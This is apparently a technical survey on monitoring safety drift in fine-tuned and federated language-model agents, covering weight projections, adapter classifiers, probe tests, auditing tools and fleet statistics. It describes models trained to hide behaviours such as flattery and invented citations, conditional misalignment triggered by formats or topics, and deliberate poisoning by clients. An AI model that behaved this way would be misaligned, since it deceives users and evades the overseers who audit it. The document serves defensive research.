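Inspecting weights takes little work because the operator doesn't have to run the model or write test prompts. A change in a model's weights has a size and a direction. If the operator knows which direction leads to unsafe behaviour, it can measure how far training has moved the weights that way.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, find an unsafe direction by training a copy of the model on unsafe answers and subtracting the original weights. Another copy, trained to prefer safe answers, gives a safe direction. If $\Delta\theta_t$ is the change in the weights after $t$ steps of ordinary training and $V$ is one of these directions, the projection is

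$$p(t) = \left\langle \Delta\theta_t, \frac{V}{\lVert V \rVert} \right\rangle$$

Suppose a model has two weights and the unsafe direction is (0.6, 0.8). A change of (3, 4) has a projection onto that direction of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, which is its full length. A change of (4, −3) has a projection of 0, but an alarm based only on size would treat it the same as the first change because both have length 5.

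Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless instructions from Dolly, a public dataset. The projection on the unsafe direction rose throughout training, while the projection on the safe direction stayed near zero. A safety score from a reward model fell only from about 5 to 4 as the unsafe projection rose from 0 to 6. Late in training, the score dropped sharply to below 1, even though the weights were moving more slowly.

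This pattern fits a sharp-edged "safety basin" and suggests that an operator could see warning signs in the weights before refusals fail. To use the projection as a warning, the operator would also need to know how far it rises in training runs that stay safe.

Wang and colleagues use the projection to score individual training examples rather than finished adapters. An example is risky if one training step on it moves the model more towards the unsafe direction than the safe one. They report that these scores carry over to other model designs and sizes, and from LoRA to full retraining. This is evidence about new models, not new training objectives. A client could compute the scores on its own device and drop the riskiest examples without showing them to anyone.

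### Reading the spectrum of an adapter

An adapter's weight change $BA$ is a sum of simple patterns, and the list of their strengths is the adapter's spectrum. Suppose one adapter has a single pattern of strength 3 and another has four patterns of strength 1.5. The two weight changes have the same overall size, because the squared strengths sum to 9 in both cases (3² and 4 × 1.5²). But their stable ranks, which are that sum divided by the largest squared strength, are 1 and 4.

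In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) used 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B. Ten healthy adapters learned by imitating good answers. Fourteen came from DPO training that rewarded worse answers, eight on harmlessness and six on helpfulness. Paul calculated another ten from the model's internal activity, without training, and took four from an earlier project. A simple classifier used the adapters' spectra and the directions of their main patterns to separate the groups.

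The classifier had an AUC of 1.00 on a test set of only 11 adapters, meaning it ranked every drifted adapter above every healthy one (guessing would give an AUC of about 0.5). None of the drifted adapters had the same training method as the healthy ones, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the method instead of the drift. The comparison between the harmlessness and helpfulness adapters is fairer because they shared a method and settings. The AUC was again 1.00, but on only five test adapters.

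The classifier failed completely on adapters made by an unfamiliar method. After training on DPO adapters, it rated every calculated adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter, an AUC of 0.00. The calculated adapters made the model write gibberish, so reading its output would have exposed them. But the result shows that a weight classifier can be confidently wrong about adapters unlike those it was trained on. It doesn't show how the classifier would handle a new objective trained by a familiar method, which a federation's operator would most need to know.

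An alarm from the weights also doesn't prove harm, so the operator would still have to test the model's behaviour. The classifier marked both the harmlessness and the helpfulness adapters as drifted. The harmlessness adapters complied with 26.6% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for the healthy ones. The helpfulness adapters complied with 15.3%, a rise too small to meet the threshold Paul had set in advance.

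### Safe-FedLLM's classifier on client updates

Clients can deliberately damage a shared model by training on harmful data. *Safe-FedLLM* describes a defence that examines each client's adapter before the server averages it. Before federated training begins, the operator simulates harmless and harmful clients, records how they change the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer, and trains a logistic regression to tell the two apart. During federated training, the server uses the regression's score for each client to multiply that client's usual weight in the average by a factor between 0 and 1. If three clients with equal data get factors of 1, 1 and 0.1, the suspicious client's share of the average falls from 33% to 5%.

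The experiments used ten clients with 500 examples each, and the server picked three of them in each of 100 rounds. The table gives safety scores for Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests, where higher is safer. Each column shows results for one of the two collections of real chats that supplied the harmless clients' data.

| Training | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no harmful clients | 90.8 | 84.8 |
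| Plain averaging, 3 of 10 clients harmful | 51.7 | 49.4 |
| Classifier on each local training step | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Classifier on a separate adapter | 91.9 | 79.4 |

The defence restores most or all of the final model's lost safety, but the safety scores don't measure how often the classifier is right. The classifier's precision, which the paper plots by round, falls steadily as the shared model changes and clients' updates become less like those the classifier was trained on. The step-by-step version therefore fixes each client's rating after round 20, so a client whose data became harmful in round 30 would keep its good rating.

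The version in the last row avoids the problem by having each client train a second adapter, used only for detection and never mixed with the shared model. This doubles the memory needed, from 20.6 GB to 41.2 GB. Both versions require clients to start from the same random seed as the classifier's training data, and a different base model would probably need a new classifier.

The classifier's training examples came from the same datasets as the clients' data, with overlapping examples removed, so the main results don't test it on unfamiliar training objectives. They also don't test it on well-meaning clients whose data weaken refusals by accident. Such clients may matter, because a stricter judge rated 75.8% of answers safe after training on LMSYS-Chat alone and 53.9% after WildChat alone. The paper's main results don't include a score for the starting model, so it is unclear how much of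 either shortfall came from training.

### What remains under secure aggregation

Secure aggregation removes the individual updates that these methods need, since the server sees only their sum. Projection partly survives, because the projection of an average is the average of the projections:

$$\left\langle \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \Delta\theta_k,\, V \right\rangle = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \left\langle \Delta\theta_k, V \right\rangle$$

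The server can therefore measure how far the clients have moved in the unsafe direction on average, but not which of them moved. With adapters, this holds only if the server obtains the true average of the products $BA$. The server cannot calculate the average of the clients' spectra from their average change in the same way. For example, if two clients have equal and opposite changes, their average is zero and contains no patterns.

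Clients could instead run the check on their own devices and send only the score, which the server could collect privately like any other score. This would suit accidental drift, where clients have no reason to lie. It would offer little protection against a client that deliberately trains on harmful data, because that client could report a false score.

### Repeating the same probes

Operators and clients can test the outputs of any agent they can query, but a changed result may not reflect a changed model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) starts with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model, so any difference between them is noise. Most of the noise came from the model's own randomness and little from the language model that scored the answers. Adding questions therefore improves precision more than using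 a better scoring model.

Kaplan wrote 30 questions about whether a model would seek more resources or freedom than its task needs, and worded each one six ways. The smallest shift these questions could detect was about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave the right answer, and 6.5 to 11 points in models that varied more. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions. For a separate set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice, Qwen3.5-9B refused 79% of those requests, down from 87%, a drop too small for the test to distinguish from chance.

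Kaplan then fine-tuned Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B on medical advice with varying shares of bad answers. The table shows the change in each model's accuracy on the 30 questions, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

| Share of bad advice | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
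| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen wrote out its thinking before answering, which hid almost all of the drift until bad advice made up 90% of the training data. An operator that tested only with reasoning on would have approved the model trained on 75% bad advice. If the operator later turned reasoning off to save money, the model would have behaved very differently with users.

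Drift in one kind of behaviour may also not show up in an overall score. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change, although answers about self-interest had worsened by about 18 points. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a similar result from a small manual test of successive Claude models on programming tasks. Database and login functions stayed stable while tasks with structured output broke, which an overall correctness score would not have shown.

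Kaplan also measured the models' internal activity with a monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built. Its readings changed steadily with the share of bad advice, even when Qwen's reasoned answers did not. According to Kaplan, they built it on four kinds of fine-tuning data and tested it on three others, where it separated harmful from harmless training almost perfectly. This is better evidence of generalisation than there is for the adapter classifiers. But using the monitor requires running the model and reading its internal state, so only someone who holds the weights can use it.

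### Changes that generic prompts miss

A model can also pass a probe set because its bad behaviour appears only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code examples and 80% ordinary, helpful chats. The model gave misaligned answers to general questions, such as how to make money quickly, less than 0.4% of the time. When they added an instruction to format the answer like code, the rate rose to 22.3%.

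The cue for misaligned answers can be a topic instead of a format. In another test, a fifth of the training data consisted of dangerous fish recipes. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Further training on 10,000 harmless chats greatly reduced the problem in the insecure-code model, but 0.41% of its answers to code-formatted questions were still misaligned.

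The bad data in these experiments were deliberate, so the rates are weak evidence about well-meaning clients. The mechanism is still a concern for personalised agents, because each client's data have their own topics and formats. A law firm's adapter might behave differently only when it works in the firm's contract template, which no generic probe set contains. To check for this, the firm could put the operator's probes in its own templates, run them locally and report only the scores.

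### Searching for unknown behaviours

An operator can let an auditor explore the model freely instead of relying on fixed probes. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and was also trained not to admit it. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

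With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many fragments of text for the audited model to continue, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read the model's internal activity did less well, and some made the auditor worse by giving it false leads. Success also depended on how the behaviour had been trained. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate over all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

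One hidden behaviour resembled the conditional failures above. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely found this behaviour through chat alone. When a tool made the model write the user's side of conversations, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

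Accidental drift should be easier to find than the behaviours Sheshadri and colleagues planted, in that nobody trains the model to conceal it. But it may also be harder to find, because the planted behaviours were narrow and distinct, while drift can be slight and spread over many behaviours. Their success rates also don't show how often an auditor would report a problem in a model that has none, because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour. Auditing 1,000 agents this way would produce 10,000 guesses. An operator could discard many of them by asking the original model the same questions and checking whether the suspected trait is new.

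### Comparing distributions and live conversations

Two-sample tests check whether two sets of scores could plausibly come from the same source. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), commercial monitoring tools commonly use one called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible score, it compares the share of old results at or below that score with the share of new results, and takes the largest difference.

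Suppose the original model scores 0.8 on each of 100 prompts, while the new one scores 0.9 on 80 of them and 0.4 on the other 20. Both average 0.8. All of the old scores are at or below 0.8, compared with only 20% of the new ones, so the largest difference between the cumulative proportions is 0.8. With 100 scores on each side, a difference above about 0.19 is significant at the 5% level. The test detects a change that doesn't show up in the average, though it doesn't indicate whether the change is good or bad.

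For outcomes such as answering or refusing, *RADE* (2026) proposes counting the requests whose outcome differs between two versions:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is version $t$'s outcome on request $x$. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, a new version refuses 50 that the old one answered and answers 50 that the old one refused. The refusal rate stays the same, but $D$ is 0.10. Some disagreement is normal, though. Kaplan cites earlier measurements in which the outputs of a single version disagreed with each other 2.8% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 7.0% for GPT-4.

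Persona-drift scoring monitors live conversations instead of testing fixed prompts. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that compares a user's prompts with example sentences about good working habits, such as checking a result, and bad ones, such as assuming success. It reached an AUC of 0.83 on real coding-agent sessions labelled by a language model. Because the system doesn't score the agent's replies, it would miss an agent that began to misbehave while its user typed the usual requests. The evaluation was also done by the product's developer.

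In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) use both sides of the exchange to measure how strongly each message shapes the next. They have not yet tested an alarm threshold or measured a false-alarm rate. The measure may also fail to separate harmful answers from good ones, since both can follow closely from their prompts.

### Drift detection by feature attribution

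In a federation that trains classifiers, the clients can also track which inputs the model relies on. In *Explainable Federated Learning*, by Jagtani, Ropinski and Kasneci, each client uses its own data to estimate how much each feature, such as salary, reduces the model's error. In one simulation, a feature became more important for some clients and less important for others, so its average importance stayed flat while the spread between clients grew.

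Their drift score compares the clients' current values with those from recent rounds. It uses the Wasserstein distance between the two sets, divided by the earlier values' standard deviation. An alarm requires the score to exceed

$$\tau = \hat{\mu}_0 + \hat{\sigma}_0\,\Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{p}{M}\right)$$

for several rounds in a row. Here $\hat{\mu}_0$ and $\hat{\sigma}_0$ are the score's mean and standard deviation in a trial period without alarms, $M$ is the number of later checks, and $p$ is the acceptable chance of any false alarm. For 52 weekly checks and a 5% chance, the threshold is 3.1 standard deviations above the mean.

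Jagtani and colleagues report better accuracy than standard drift detectors on four datasets, and about 25% less delay. But to avoid false alarms while the model is improving, they let an alarm begin only in a round when the average error rises. If the average error keeps falling while some clients get worse results, no alarm can begin, so the method would miss the silent failures that the spread could reveal. The method also needs a short list of input features, which a language model doesn't have.

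### The arithmetic of a fleet

Suppose each of 1,000 agents answers 400 harmful prompts, and the original model refuses 95% of them. The standard error for one agent is about 1.1 points. An update then lowers every agent's refusal rate by 0.2 standard errors, or 0.22 points. Nobody could see this in a single agent. But averaging 1,000 independent results divides the random error by $\sqrt{1000}$, so the shift in the average, measured in its own standard errors, is

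$$0.2 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 6.3$$

Chance alone produces a score beyond 2 in either direction about 5% of the time, and one beyond 6 practically never.

Pooling works less well when only some agents drift. The table compares four tests. The group column gives the result of pooling 50 agents, including any that drifted together. The spread column gives the number of standard deviations by which the sum of all the agents' squared scores exceeds the value expected by chance.

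| What has changed | All agents pooled | Group of 50 pooled | Spread | Alarms if each agent is tested at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Every agent, by 0.2 standard errors | 6.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 55 |
| One group of 50, by 1 standard error | 1.6 | 7.1 | 1.1 | 56 |
| Five scattered agents, by 6 standard errors | 0.9 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 55 |

Each kind of drift shows up clearly in only one of the first three tests. The number of individual alarms is nearly useless, because about 50 healthy agents fail by chance and the total hardly changes. In the last row, the five bad agents are among the 55 alarms, but the operator can't tell which they are without looking at the size of each score.

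A stricter threshold helps with severe drift. If the operator flags only agents that score at least 4.1, the chance of any false alarm among 1,000 agents is about 5%, and an agent that has shifted by 6 standard errors still has a 97% chance of detection. An agent that has shifted by 3 standard errors has only a 14% chance of detection. Retesting is a good compromise for these smaller shifts. If the operator tests all the agents at the 5% level and uses new prompts to retest those that fail, about 2.5 healthy agents fail both tests, while an agent that has shifted by 3 standard errors has a 72% chance of failing both.

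The score of 6.3 holds only if errors are independent and the baseline is known exactly. If the operator measured the baseline only once, with 400 prompts, that measurement's error would affect all 1,000 comparisons and the score would fall back to 0.2. Rerunning the baseline alongside every agent gives 4.5. Servers can also introduce a shared error, which adding agents on the same server would not remove. Kaplan found that an unchanged model's results varied by up to 3 points between servers, more than ten times the shift in this example. Differential privacy at ε = 1 would also reduce the score, from 6.3 to about 1.5.

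Understated standard errors cause the opposite problem, too many false alarms. Kaplan cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the reported errors were half their true size, testing each agent at the 5% level would produce about 330 false alarms instead of 50.

### A monitoring routine

These results suggest a routine for operators whose agents change through training or memory. The individual steps have some experimental support, but none of these works tests the whole routine on a live fleet.

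1. Keep the original approved model as a fixed baseline. Compare each new version with it as well as with the previous version, because a slow loss over many rounds can pass every comparison between neighbours.
2. Measure the noise by testing the baseline against itself. Run it on the same servers and in the same session as the agents.
3. Use a permanent set of probes and a fresh set, as *RADE* recommends. Include harmless requests, and test each agent with its adapter and memory in place, with reasoning on and off, and in its client's usual formats.
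4. For each behaviour, test the whole fleet, each group and the spread between agents. Retest any agent that fails individually.
5. Save each version of the weights, memory, instructions and settings.
6. Decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback to an earlier version, and test again afterwards.

The thresholds in step 4 must allow for the number of tests. Ten behaviours, 20 groups and 52 weeks make 10,400 tests a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in that year at 5%, the operator would need a threshold of about 4.4. The pooled score of 6.3 and the group score of 7.1 would still exceed it.

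Saved versions of an agent's weights help the operator find which update caused a fault. If an agent fails after 64 updates, the operator can test the version from update 32, then the one from update 16 if that version fails or update 48 if it passes, and so on. Six tests are enough to find the faulty update, provided the fault persisted once it appeared. Adapters are small enough to make saving many versions practical. At 35 MB each, the size Hu and colleagues reported for a GPT-3 adapter, 50 versions for each of 1,000 agents take up 1.75 TB.

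A rollback should undo only the faulty change. The operator can restore a single drifted agent alone, but a faulty shared update requires restoring every agent, which also undoes anything the update improved. The operator must restore the memory as well as the adapter, or the restored agent will still use the same misleading notes. If clients then resume training on the same data, the drift will probably return, so the operator also has to change the training, for example by adding safety examples.
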